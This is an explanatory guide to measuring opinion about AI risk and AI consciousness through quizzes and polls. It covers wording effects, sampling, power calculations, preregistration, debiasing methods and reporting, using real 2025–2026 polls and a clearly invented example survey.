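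People can also override the calculation when they dislike the answer. Liam Robins considered 11 reasons why AI might not cause catastrophe and arrived at a probability of about 37.5% that it would, as he recalls in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why*. This seemed far too high to him, so he adjusted for possible biases and other factors to reach 3.38%. A year later his figure was 17.42%. The adjustments had reduced his first result by a factor of about 11, more than most steps in the calculation. They may have been sensible, but a quiz that published only the final figure would give a false impression of precision.

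### Public quizzes

*We made a map of the doom debate* (Herrington and colleagues, 2026) presents an online tool that adds the probabilities of separate routes to catastrophe instead of multiplying the probabilities of the steps in one route. Users divide the future into branches, such as danger from a single AI and danger from several. The tool multiplies the probability of each branch by the probability of catastrophe within it, then adds the results. If a user gives the first branch a 60% chance with a 10% risk of catastrophe, and the second a 40% chance with a 20% risk, the total is 6% plus 8%, or 14%.

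Adding up the probabilities of different routes to a danger avoids leaving routes out, but people tend to give a higher total when the danger is split into more branches, as support theory predicts. Extra branches therefore probably raise the estimate in a quiz that adds probabilities, whereas extra steps lower it in a quiz that multiplies them.

The tool has other weaknesses. Users can change the event from "existential catastrophe" to "everyone dies" or "a bioweapon gets deployed", but their numbers stay the same, so they have to remember to reconsider each one. The reset button sets everything to 50%, which gives a total of 50% before the user has expressed any view. The tool also offers ready-made answers for famous people, which an AI estimated from their public statements, and these could anchor users' own answers. Some readers thought the question about whether the AI knows it is causing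 danger was irrelevant, and wanted questions about government action and the speed of AI progress. But the tool also accepts ranges and shows which answers affect the total most, which both make it harder to take one number too seriously.

The AI Risk Calculator is more openly one-sided. Jha introduces it in *I Measured Existential AI Risk To See If It’s Real* by saying that humanity seems to be "barreling toward a cliff". The calculator then multiplies the user's assumptions to give the chance that AI could do "Very Bad Things" that humans couldn't stop. Those could be anything from a financial crash to extinction, so two people with the same score may be worried about different events.

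A quiz's labels can also mislead. *AI Safety Compass*, a 40-question quiz, places people on a line from "No Alignment", which it describes as scepticism about AI risks, to "Pro Alignment", which means giving priority to safety research. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely but wants more research on making AI reliable has no obvious place on that line. The quiz would need to score belief in the risks and support for research separately.

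*snav's Shortform* presents a quiz, in the style of twenty questions, that helps people find out which theory of consciousness they hold. snav deliberately left out a definition of consciousness because people's definitions differ and the quiz is meant to reveal them. Readers objected that many people use "consciousness" to mean awareness of one's own thinking, while philosophers usually mean experience. One reader wanted a definition at the start so that everyone would answer the same question.

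Leaving "conscious" undefined makes sense in a quiz that helps people explore their own views, because a definition could steer them towards the creator's theory. But the results would be a poor measure of how many people think AI has experiences, because two people could agree about everything a machine can do and feel and still disagree about whether to call it conscious. A researcher who wanted to use the quiz as a survey could define the word first for a random half of participants, and ask the other half at the end what they had taken it to mean.

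## Judging a published poll on AI

Most people meet a survey as one number in a headline, and two honest numbers can seem to contradict each other. The newsletter Second Raven, in *What Do People Really Think About AI*, compares two from 2025. Ipsos found Americans almost evenly split on whether AI has more benefits than drawbacks, 42% to 41%. Pew found that 50% were more concerned than excited about AI, and only 10% more excited than concerned. A reader can usually work out where such a gap comes from by following these steps:

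1. Find the full questionnaire. Pollsters often publish it with the results in a document called a *topline*. Check who answered, when, and who paid.
2. Read whatever came just before the question in the headline.
3. List the answers people could choose, including any middle option and "not sure".
4. Check what the pollster told people "AI" meant, if anything.
5. Look for randomised versions of the question.
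6. Compare figures over time only if the wording stayed identical.

The sample can matter as much as the question, especially if anyone can sign up to the panel. Roser (2026) gives an example in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, published on Our World in Data. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to its own panel, which it recruits at random, 3% agreed.

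### Two polls from 2025

The exact questions are in Ipsos (2025) and in the questionnaire for Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 173* (2025).

| | Ipsos, March–April 2025 | Pew, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How much do you agree that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks"? | Does "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" make you feel excited or concerned? |
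| Options | Agree or disagree | More excited, more concerned, or equally both |
| Respondents | Online adults under 75 | Adults from a randomly recruited panel |
| Result | 42% agree, 41% disagree | 50% more concerned, 10% more excited, 38% equally both |

Someone who likes a translation app but dreads what AI will do to jobs could agree with the Ipsos statement and still tell Pew they are more concerned than excited. The Ipsos survey suggests that many people feel this way. When Ipsos asked the same Americans about their feelings, 64% said AI products and services made them nervous and 38% said they made them excited. The pollster, dates and respondents were the same, so a different sample can't explain the change from a tie to a 26-point gap.

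Pew's five-to-one ratio also depends on its middle option, which 38% of people chose. If Pew had made those people pick a side and they had split evenly, concern would have led 69% to 29%, a bit over two to one. If they had all picked excitement, concern would still have led 50% to 48%. So the poll is good evidence that concern is more common than excitement, but much weaker evidence of the size of the gap.

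Ipsos also differed in asking about products and services, which may bring to mind things people have chosen to use. In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked about the benefits and drawbacks of AI "for society". This time the drawbacks led by 36% to 25%, while 20% called the two about equal and 19% answered "don't know". YouGov used an opt-in panel and different answer options, so the words "for society" may not explain the whole difference.

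### An attempt to repeat the Ipsos poll

In October 2025, Second Raven put the Ipsos statement to 500 US adults and then had an AI interviewer ask what they had been thinking of. Most had pictured tools such as ChatGPT, while others had pictured voice assistants, fitness trackers or something futuristic. The bigger divide was between people who had considered only AI's effects on individuals and the 36% who had also considered its effects on society.

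| What people considered | Agreed that benefits outweigh drawbacks | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Only effects on individuals | 62% | 10% |
| At least some effects on society | 31% | 39% |
| Everyone | 50% | 20% |

Second Raven concludes that what people were thinking about entirely determined their answers. The study can't show that, because nobody randomly assigned people to think about themselves or society. Those who already disliked AI may have brought up jobs and surveillance to explain an answer they had given for other reasons.

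Second Raven also failed to reproduce the result it was trying to explain. Ipsos found a one-point lead for the benefits, while Second Raven found a 30-point lead. If the percentages in the table held for everyone, about 87% of people would have to be thinking about society to produce a tie. The polls probably differed in some other way too, perhaps in their answer options, since 30% of Second Raven's respondents neither agreed nor disagreed, compared with 17% of Ipsos's.

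Surveys that ask about both sides of the divide give better evidence for it. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), conducted in February 2026, 16% of Americans expected AI to have a positive impact on society over the next 20 years and 40% expected a negative one. Asked about the impact on themselves, 23% expected a positive one and 31% a negative one. Everyone answered the question about society first, which may have affected their second answer. But Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) describes a similar pattern. Optimists outnumbered pessimists about personal benefits in four of six countries, while pessimists outnumbered optimists about society in three, including the United States.

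### A sentence that disappeared

Until 2026, Pew introduced its question about how much people had heard about AI by explaining that AI is "designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", such as recognising speech or pictures. With that explanation, the share who had heard "a lot" rose in seven-point steps from 26% in December 2022 to 33%, 40% and then 47%. In February 2026, Pew left the explanation out, and the share was 48%.

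Awareness may have levelled off, or it may have kept rising while the missing sentence lowered the figure, for example because nothing now reminded people that image-recognition software counts as AI. The published results can't separate these explanations. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) plots all five figures as one trend, with an asterisk on the last. The results support its claim that awareness has grown greatly since 2022, because 21 points of the 22-point rise came before the change, but they wouldn't support a claim that awareness stalled in 2026.

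Pew Research Center could have kept the old sentence for a random half of the panel. It already splits the panel this way in the questionnaire for its *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), asking one half about Claude and the other about Gemini.

The question about concern and excitement kept its wording, but the missing sentence changed what people read before it. In June 2025, people read the definition of AI one question earlier. The questionnaire for Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) shows no definition before the concern question, which came first among the questions Pew released from the June 2026 survey. Concern went from 50% to 52%, a change small enough to be chance. This is mildly reassuring, though a real shift in opinion and an effect of the missing definition could have cancelled each other out.

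The larger movement in that series is easier to trust. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) lists the results back to 2021, when the question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and 37% were more concerned than excited. With the present wording, the share was 38% in December 2022 and 52% in August 2023, and it has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The 14-point jump happened between two surveys that used the same question, so the change of wording after 2021 can't explain it.

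Even a reliable trend applies only to the question pollsters asked. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), 35% of Americans agreed with the Ipsos statement about benefits in 2022, and agreement rose four points by 2024. It reached 42% in 2025. Over roughly the same years, Americans became more worried about AI but also more likely to think AI products are worth having.

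### What survives a change of wording

Roser compared five US surveys from 2026 with randomly recruited samples and found more negative than positive answers in each. Pew asked about feelings. Gallup asked whether AI does more harm than good, and Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* gives the share who said it does. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI's effects on the United States over the next decade (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*). Quinnipiac University asked by telephone about harm and good.

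| Survey | Negative | Positive | Any other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | 52% | 9% | 39% |
| Gallup, May | Nearly 40% | 9% | About half |
| Annenberg, June–July | 42% | 17% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac, March | 55% | 34% | 11% |

Ipsos ran the fifth survey, as well as the 2025 poll that ended in a tie. This time it asked about society, and ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that most people called AI bad for it. Only 2% called it "extremely good", while 17% called it "extremely bad".

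The positive share ranges from 9% to 34%, and is highest in the survey where the fewest people gave an answer that was neither positive nor negative. The negative share varies much less. The five surveys' agreement that opinion leans negative is therefore impressive, but Roser's title, "No matter how you ask", slightly overstates it. All five asked about AI in general or its effect on the country. Questions about products people use, such as the one Ipsos asked in 2025, can still produce a tie or a positive result.

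Opinion about the speed of AI progress also seems to stay similar when the wording changes. In February 2026, Pew asked, "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing..." and 63% chose "too quickly", 2% "too slowly" and 19% "at about the right pace", while 16% weren't sure. In October, an AP-NORC poll found that 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). The two figures are so close partly by luck, since the polls were eight months apart, but both polls found a clear majority despite their different wording.

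Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours that on some questions about AI, up to about a fifth of people choose "not sure" when Pew offers it. Majorities in polls that offer this option therefore aren't directly comparable with majorities in polls that don't.

### Concern about human survival

In September 2026, Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Roser reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, and concludes that 73% of Americans believe there is such a risk. That is a reasonable reading, but Quinnipiac didn't ask respondents how likely they thought the threat was. Someone who puts the chance at 1% could sensibly be very concerned, given what is at stake.

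The research organisation Rethink Priorities made this objection to an earlier YouGov question and tried to separate the possible meanings in a poll of 2,444 US adults in April 2023. It found that:

- 28% worried at least a fair amount in daily life about AI's negative effects.
- 22% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years.
- 9% thought so for the next 10 years.
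- 4% picked AI from a list as the most likely cause of extinction.

YouGov had recently asked how likely AI was to cause extinction, without giving a time limit, and 44% said very or somewhat likely. These figures are too old to describe current opinion, but they show how much the share of people who seem to fear extinction depends on the question.

### Polls on regulation

The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of Americans think the government has done "too little" to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. This doesn't show that they expect regulation to work. In Pew's February survey, only 5% had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 67% had not too much or none.

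Support for a specific policy is harder to measure. In January 2023, Monmouth University asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 55% were in favour and 41% against. Three months later, Rethink Priorities asked a very similar question and found 70% in favour and 21% against. Monmouth's respondents expected more harm from AI than those in the later poll, yet were less keen on regulation. Monmouth had described AI as computers that can "think for themselves", which might alarm people, but an alarming description can't easily explain both differences. The samples and dates also differed.

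Randomised comparisons would settle such questions, but they are rare in public polls on regulation or extinction. GovAI's *Topline questionnaire* includes one from an older survey of 2,000 Americans. Each person read that "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" require careful management, and 84%, 82% and 82% agreed, so the choice of noun made almost no difference. But hardly anyone objects to careful management, which left little room for wording to matter. A proposal with an obvious drawback, such as slower medical research, would be a better test of wording effects.

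In 2023, YouGov also tried three wordings of a question about pausing some AI research. Support ranged from 58% to 61%, and was 60% for the version that included a short statement of opposition. Rethink Priorities then found 51% support, and thought its more neutral wording might explain the difference. It told respondents that "some" technology leaders wanted a pause, while one YouGov version gave the number as more than 1,000. It also added that other leaders disagreed. That addition is probably not the main reason for the lower support, since a statement of opposition barely affected YouGov's result.

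### Polls with a sponsor

Companies and campaigns pay for polls too, and even if the pollster is honest, a sponsor can influence the result by choosing the questions and deciding which answers to release. Ipsos' *Our Life With AI 2025* (2026) reports a poll of about 21,000 adults in 21 countries that Ipsos ran for Google. The US respondents came from KnowledgePanel, the randomly recruited panel Ipsos also used for ABC News, so there is little reason to distrust that sample. But the document describes its contents as "some of the findings", and readers can't know what the others were.

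Leaving questions out of a published poll isn't proof of bias. YouGov notes that it did not report 66 questions from its August 2025 survey, and Pew marks where it is holding questions back for later. But these gaps mean readers can't always check what respondents saw just before a question. This matters most with a campaign's poll, which may have shown them a persuasive message.

Rethink Priorities hoped its results would inform advocacy for reducing AI risk. It still published findings that might not help that advocacy, including that 48% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm and only 31% expected more harm than good. Publishing results that don't suit the pollster's aims is a better sign of a trustworthy poll than not having a sponsor.

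### What a published figure can support

A single poll can support a claim about which way opinion leans if the lead is large and would hold however the people in the middle had answered. Pew's 2025 result narrowly passes this strict test. The claim is stronger when other pollsters ask different questions and find the same lean, as they have on AI's effect on society.

To support a claim about a trend, polls need to ask the same question of similar samples, ideally with the same questions before it. Differences between groups are often more reliable than the percentages themselves, because both groups answered the same question. For example, Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) reports that Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned about AI in 2021 and 2023, but that the gap had disappeared by 2025. In June 2026, 56% of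 Democrats were mainly concerned, compared with 49% of Republicans.

The size of such a partisan gap still depends on the wording. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). This 24-point gap is more than three times the one in the Pew survey. Some wordings also raise a separate political dispute. In 2023, Rethink Priorities found more support among Democrats for a federal regulator, but no party difference over a pause in research.

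Of the claims people draw from polls, the exact percentage who hold a view is the least often justified. Pew gives a margin of error of 1.8 points for its June 2026 figures, but this covers only chance differences in who was sampled, and a different question can move the result by 20 points or more. Anyone who quotes a percentage should quote the question with it. For example, a writer can accurately report that 38% of Americans are very concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", but not that 73% expect AI to wipe people out, because Quinnipiac didn't ask them that.

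## Testing and reporting a questionnaire

Readers of a published poll have to work out for themselves how much its wording mattered. The researchers who write a questionnaire can find out directly, by testing the questions beforehand and comparing versions during the survey. The invented example in this section follows a survey of 1,100 adults, which starts from this draft:

1. How likely is it that AI will lead to a catastrophe?
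2. Do you think AI is conscious?

### Asking people to think aloud

*Cognitive interviewing* is a cheap first test. Researchers use it to check whether a question conveys the meaning they intended, according to the University of Michigan's guide *Cognitive Interviewing*. *The Serendiptionnaire* (2026) describes the two main techniques. In *think-aloud*, people say what they are reading, how they interpret it and how they arrive at an answer. In *probing*, the interviewer asks follow-up questions, such as "What did you count as a catastrophe?"

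These interviews can reveal differences that the researcher would not have guessed. *Validating an Instrument for Teachers' Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Education* (2024) describes five trainee teachers who thought aloud while filling in a questionnaire. One said they could use "AI-based tools" but probably not "AI technology", because they knew nothing about it. The researchers replaced "technologies" with "tools" or "applications", and revised six items in all. *Creating benchmarkable components to measure the quality of AI-enhanced developer tools* (2025) describes interviews with Google engineers that revealed vague questions and *double-barrelled* ones, which ask about two things at once. A question about "extinction or disempowerment" is arguably double-barrelled too.

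In the example, one person takes "catastrophe" to mean mass unemployment and another takes it to mean extinction. On the second question, one person thinks of ChatGPT and another thinks of robots that don't exist yet. A third says "conscious" means knowing that you exist.

The researcher can then either document these interpretations or repair the question, a distinction that *The Serendiptionnaire* takes from the survey methodologist Gordon Willis. A question about "catastrophe" needs repair, because forecasts of different events can't sensibly be averaged. A question that uses "conscious" needs a definition too, but the researcher should first record what people take the word to mean.

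Researchers commonly do between 5 and 15 interviews per round. Blair, Conrad and colleagues (2006), in *The Effect of Sample Size on Cognitive Interview Findings*, tested whether that is enough. They took 60 questions from established surveys, deliberately damaged each one, and ran 90 interviews, which uncovered 210 different problems. When they repeatedly drew random samples from those interviews, samples of 5 uncovered 46 of the problems on average, samples of 15 uncovered 93, and samples of 50 uncovered 169. Small samples uncovered a larger share of the serious problems than of the others, but still missed some serious ones.

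A two-question survey has fewer problems to find, but rare ones are still easy to miss. If a misunderstanding shows up in one interview out of ten, five interviews have a 41% chance of catching it and fifteen have a 79% chance. Splitting the fifteen into three rounds of five, with revisions after each round, would also test whether the revisions worked.

Language models can also help predict how people will answer new questions on average. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, had GPT-4.1 imitate 1,271 people from a 2025 survey of the Baltimore area and predict the answers to 22 questions new in 2026. The model ranked the questions fairly well by their average answer (a rank correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be perfect). It did much worse at predicting which questions would divide conservatives from liberals (0.08), though real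 differences between those groups were small. Its simulated answers also varied less from person to person than real answers did.

A researcher could use such predictions to drop questions that nearly everyone will answer the same way. The predictions don't show whether people understand a question, and Bafna and colleagues didn't test this. On questions about AI minds, a model's answers may also reflect how its developer trained it to talk about itself.

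### The rival versions

After the interviews, the researcher writes two versions of each question:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | What is the probability that an AI catastrophe will happen by 31 December 2100? | What is the probability that the world will get to 31 December 2100 without an AI catastrophe? |
| Experience | What is the probability that any AI system in use today has subjective experience? | What is the probability that any AI system in use today is conscious? |

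Both versions of the first question define an AI catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of all people within five years, mainly because of what an AI system did or what people did with one. Both versions of the second explain that there would be "something it is like" to be such a system. Each definition stays on the screen with its question. The survey behind *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* also repeated its definitions at the top of every page that used the terms.

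The two catastrophe questions describe the same event, so someone who answers 5% to version A should answer 95% to version B. The researcher subtracts each version B answer from 100 before comparing the two versions. Respondents answer in percentages, can use decimals, and can tick "I have no idea". A larger survey could also test the order-of-magnitude format recommended for small risks.

For each respondent, the software randomly chooses the version of the catastrophe question, the version of the experience question, and which question comes first (counterbalancing). It makes each choice separately and saves it. This produces eight groups of about 138 people, but each comparison of wordings can use the whole sample, with about 550 people per version.

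### How many people it takes

The *power* of a comparison is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one as large less than 5% of the time. To compare the share of people who give a certain answer under two versions, the number needed per version is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

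p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, and d is the difference between them. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. When both shares are near 50%, the part in square brackets is about 0.5. Detecting a 10-point difference then takes 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.01, or about 390 people per version. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 1,570 per version, because halving the difference quadruples the sample.

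These figures suit questions about AI risk quite well. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the share of researchers who gave extinction or similar disempowerment at least a 10% chance was close to 50%, ranging from 41% to 51%. The next table shows the smallest difference that samples of various sizes would have an 80% chance of detecting if half of each sample got each of two versions.

| Total sample | Smallest difference |
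|---|---|
| 29 (AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament) | About 50 points |
| 100 | 28 points |
| 582 (AI researchers surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues) | 12 points |
| 1,100 (the invented example) | 8 points |
| 2,778 (everyone surveyed by Grace and colleagues) | 5 points |

Even large expert surveys can miss effects big enough to matter in a headline. In that survey, 1,321 people answered the first extinction question and 661 answered the second. With groups of that size, a real 4-point difference had only about a 40% chance of reaching statistical significance.

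There may also be too few experts. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 3,140 respondents in total. At the 15% response rate in that survey, a researcher would need to invite about 21,000 people, more than the 18,459 that Grace and colleagues could reach.

With a small group of experts, it can help to ask the same people both versions a few weeks apart. Suppose 20% of them would give a high answer only to version A, and 10% only to version B. The difference is again 10 points, but about 230 people would be enough to detect it, compared with 780 in two separate groups. But people may remember their first answer and repeat it, so half should get version A first, and the researcher should also report the first answers separately.

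If even that is impossible, the researcher should publish the margin of error on the difference. Suppose 50 experts saw each version and the shares differed by 3 points. The margin would be about 20 points either way, so the researcher could not conclude that wording made no difference.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

A researcher who looks at the results before choosing what to test can usually find a comparison that seems interesting. Researchers prevent this through *preregistration*, which means posting a dated plan on a public website before the data come in. Bafna and colleagues registered their predictions and tests before the 2026 survey began. Two of their six main predictions failed, one with a p-value of 0.079. Without a plan, they could easily have called that result promising or left it out.

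The plan for the example has six parts:

- The main measure for each question is the share of people who give a probability of at least 10%. The researcher will also report medians and quartiles.
- There are two main comparisons, one per question. The smaller p-value has to be below 0.025, and if it is, the larger one has to be below 0.05. This is the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which Dreksler and colleagues also used, and it makes false alarms less likely when there are several tests.
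- A difference of 5 points or more is large enough to matter.
- The researcher will exclude only blank answers, answers outside 0–100% and "I have no idea", and will report how many there were for each version.
- If the versions differ and a later check shows that one confused many people, the headline will use the other.
- The researcher will label any other analysis as exploratory.

Even defensible rules for excluding or recoding answers can change an average. In their questions about timing, Grace and colleagues excluded 555 answers from 206 people because the probabilities fell as the years went on, which is impossible. In 2022 they replaced "never" with the latest year anyone else gave, but in 2023 they treated it as 100 million years. Excluding confused people can also spoil a comparison between wordings. If version B confuses more people and the researcher removes them, the two groups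 are no longer alike, and the evidence that version B is confusing is lost.

### Do any remedies work?

Telling people to think carefully, the easiest way to try to reduce wording effects, did not help in the 2015 study of philosophers and other academics. In *On Second Thought*, Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021) tried to make people reflect by making them wait before answering, offering them money, asking them to give reasons, or giving them a task meant to put them in an analytical frame of mind. None of these methods changed participants' judgments about well-known philosophical cases, including some about whether a person whose belief is true by luck really *knows* it.

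This doesn't rule out every kind of reflection. Kneer and colleagues tested whether reflection would change how people judged the cases, which isn't quite the same as testing whether it would shrink a wording effect. They also didn't test a long conversation in which someone challenges a person's answer, but a survey can't usually include one, and the methods it can include are the ones that failed.

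The researcher could also warn people that wording might sway them, but a one-line warning probably wouldn't help. The closest evidence comes from Schwitzgebel and Cushman, who found that philosophers who already knew about framing effects were as susceptible to them as the rest.

People may need to see the other description rather than think of it themselves. *DeFrame* (2026) found that in language models, general instructions to reason or reflect often left large differences between framings, while a method that made the model consider an alternative framing consistently reduced them. People may not respond the same way.

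Training takes longer and has a mixed record. Schwitzgebel and Cushman review research in which education had fairly limited effects on reasoning errors. In one experiment, a 40-hour course in formal logic didn't improve students' performance on a standard logic puzzle. Practice with feedback may work better than lectures. *Debiasing Architectural Decision-Making* (2025) describes a workshop for software designers in which a researcher demonstrated techniques, such as listing at least one drawback of each solution, and then helped participants use them. Few survey respondents would complete such a workshop. AI researchers who forecast test scores became better calibrated in their second year. That is evidence about accuracy, but nobody varied the wording of their questions, so it doesn't show whether framing affected them less.

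The best results come from showing people their own inconsistent answers. For *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell University students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. Some choices appeared twice in different forms, for example as a two-stage gamble and as a single gamble with the same overall odds. When a student's answers conflicted, the researchers used software to show the student both answers and ask whether it made sense to choose the same option both times or different ones. Students who thought their answers should match could change either or both.

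Among the 237 students who returned for a second session a few weeks later, inconsistent answers fell from 22.4% of the possible cases to 8.4%. The researchers estimated that random error in the choices fell by 70%, with no clear change in how cautious the students were on average.

Students might have changed their answers just because the software seemed to expect it. To check this, Benjamin and colleagues also let them revise answers that were already consistent. The students revised those only 1.9% of the time, compared with 46% for inconsistent answers. This shows that they weren't changing answers at random, but they may still have felt pressure to be consistent. One kind of inconsistency, which involved what might have happened but didn't, persisted through every round, perhaps because the students didn't consider it a mistake.

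Someone who gives a 5% chance of catastrophe under one wording and 20% under another might settle on either figure. The procedure shows which answer they stand by after seeing both, but not which is more accurate.

Group discussion didn't settle the disagreement about AI risk in the 2022 forecasting tournament, but the organisers hadn't designed it to test whether discussion reduces framing effects. Discussion might reduce them if one member points out an ambiguity, but it could also make them worse if everyone moves towards the first number they hear. A proper test would randomly assign different wordings to different groups. It would need many groups, because people who have talked to each other no longer give independent answers, and twenty groups of eight could provide little more information than twenty separate respondents.

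Researchers can't reward people for correctly predicting extinction, because nobody would be left to collect the money. Grace and colleagues and Dreksler and colleagues offered $50 for taking part, not for accuracy. A researcher could pay for accurate forecasts of next year's test scores, but that might not make people more careful in their forecasts for 2100. Paying them to predict the group's median answer would only reward knowing what others think.

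None of these experiments tested whether a remedy makes forecasts of AI catastrophe, or judgments about AI minds, less sensitive to wording. Reconciliation seems the most promising remedy to try. In the example, the researcher adds it at the end, after recording the main answers. Everyone answers the other version of the catastrophe question, sees both answers on the same scale, and can change either or both. People whose answers already match can change them too.

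### Reporting the results

Suppose that all 1,100 people give usable answers. These are the invented results before reconciliation, with version B of the catastrophe question already subtracted from 100:

| | Version A | Version B | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe: gave at least 10% | 34% | 46% | 40% |
| Catastrophe: median (middle half of answers) | 5% (1–15%) | 5% (2–35%) | 5% (1–20%) |
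| Experience: gave at least 10% | 30% | 34% | 32% |
| Experience: median (middle half of answers) | 2% (0–15%) | 2% (0–20%) | 2% (0–15%) |

A typical press release would say that 40% of adults see at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, with a margin of error of 3 points. The margin is correct for this mix of wordings. If the researcher repeated the survey many times with the same mix, about 95% of the results would be within 3 points of the figure for the whole population. But readers will take it to mean that the answer is between 37% and 43%, and neither wording produced a figure in that range.

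The wording gap is 12 points, with a margin of error of about 6, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Surveying four times as many people would cut the sampling margin to 1.5 points, but the gap would stay about the same. A fair summary would be: "Between 34% and 46% of adults gave an AI catastrophe at least a 10% chance, depending on how we asked. The margin of sampling error is about 4 points for each version."

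Combining the 3 and the 12 into one margin would be a mistake. The sampling margin is based on random selection, but nobody drew the two wordings at random from all possible wordings. A third version might have given 25% or 60%, so the result can vary by at least as much as the range across the versions tested.

Both medians are 5%, so reporting only the medians would have hidden the problem. The top quarter of answers started at 35% for version B but at 15% for version A. Real surveys need the spread too. When Dreksler and colleagues asked AI researchers for the year by which AI had a 50% chance of having subjective experience, the median answer was 2050, but the mean was 2101 and the standard deviation was 207 years. Saying "AI researchers expect it by 2050" would leave out how much they disagreed.

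The result for experience is less clear. The 4-point gap has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so the true difference could range from 1.5 points in the opposite direction to 9.5 points in this one. That range includes differences of 5 points or more, which the researcher had decided in advance were large enough to matter. The researcher therefore can't say that "conscious" and "subjective experience" are interchangeable here, only that a difference of more than about 10 points is unlikely.

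The report should also include the full text of every version, with its definitions, answer options and whatever came before it. Otherwise, readers can easily miss a small change in a question. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) gives an example from a US Census Bureau survey. Until October 2025, the Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", and the share saying yes eventually reached about 10%. In November it began asking about use in "any of its business functions", and the figure jumped to 17%. Some researchers had taken the earlier low figures as evidence that AI was spreading slowly among firms, although the question left out uses such as marketing and accounting.

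The Census Bureau had also prepared interviews to test a longer set of AI questions. Its *Cognitive Interviewing Protocol* (2024) lists what interviewers should find out, including whether people could answer as intended and how to fix any problems. Publishing such a document lets readers see what the researchers checked. Grace and colleagues put their questions and anonymised data online, so others can redo the analysis with different choices.

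### When to average the versions

The pooled 40% in the example depends on how the researcher divided the sample. If three-quarters of the people had seen version A, the pooled figure would have been 37% without any change in opinion. An average over versions depends on the share of people who saw each one, so the report has to state those shares.

Averaging the results from two versions of a question makes sense if there is no good reason to prefer either version and their errors might partly cancel out. It also works for tracking trends, as long as the mix of versions stays the same, as it did for the two date formats in the surveys by Grace and colleagues.

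If one version is better, averaging the two results just adds some of the worse version's error. In the example, the reconciliation step suggests that version B is worse. Once people have seen both questions together, the share giving at least 10% is 35% among those who first saw version A and 37% among those who first saw version B. Nearly all of the change is in the second group. Many of them say they missed the word "without" and entered the chance of a catastrophe, so an answer of 5% became 95% when the researcher subtracted it from 100%.

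That mistake could explain the whole gap. Under version A, 66% of people gave less than 10%. If 18% of version B's readers missed the word, about 12% of the sample (18% of 66%) would have moved from below 10% to above it. The researcher should therefore use 34% as the headline figure, as the plan allows, and publish the 46% with an explanation.

Without the plan, readers might suspect the researcher of picking the less alarming figure. The researcher should prefer a version because of evidence about how people understood it, such as interviews or reconciled answers, and not because its result seems plausible. Sometimes there is no such evidence. If people had understood both versions perfectly and still answered differently, neither figure would better represent their real opinion, and the researcher should report the range as the main result.

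### A checklist

**Before the survey**

1. Write down the decision or claim that the answers are meant to support.
2. Choose respondents who can answer that question, and ask every group the same versions.
3. Define the event or capacity, the system, the date and any conditions.
4. Pick a format that allows very small probabilities, "never" and "I don't know".
5. Interview about 15 people as they think aloud, and revise the questions after every five.
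6. Write at least two versions of each important question.
7. Calculate the smallest difference between versions that the sample could detect.
8. Publish the plan, including the main comparisons, the exclusions and the rule for choosing a headline.

**During the survey**

9. Let the software assign versions and question order at random, and save both.
10. Put general questions before specific ones, and open questions before lists.
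11. Record the main answers before showing anyone a second wording.
12. Show people any answers that conflict, and let them keep or change them.

**In the report**

13. Give the result for each version beside the pooled figure, and say how the sample was split.
14. State the sampling margin and the range across versions separately.
15. Give medians with the middle half of the answers, and the number of people behind each figure.
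16. Report exclusions, dropouts and "don't know" answers for each version.
17. Publish the full questionnaire, in order, and the anonymised data.
18. Put the wording of the question next to the headline number.
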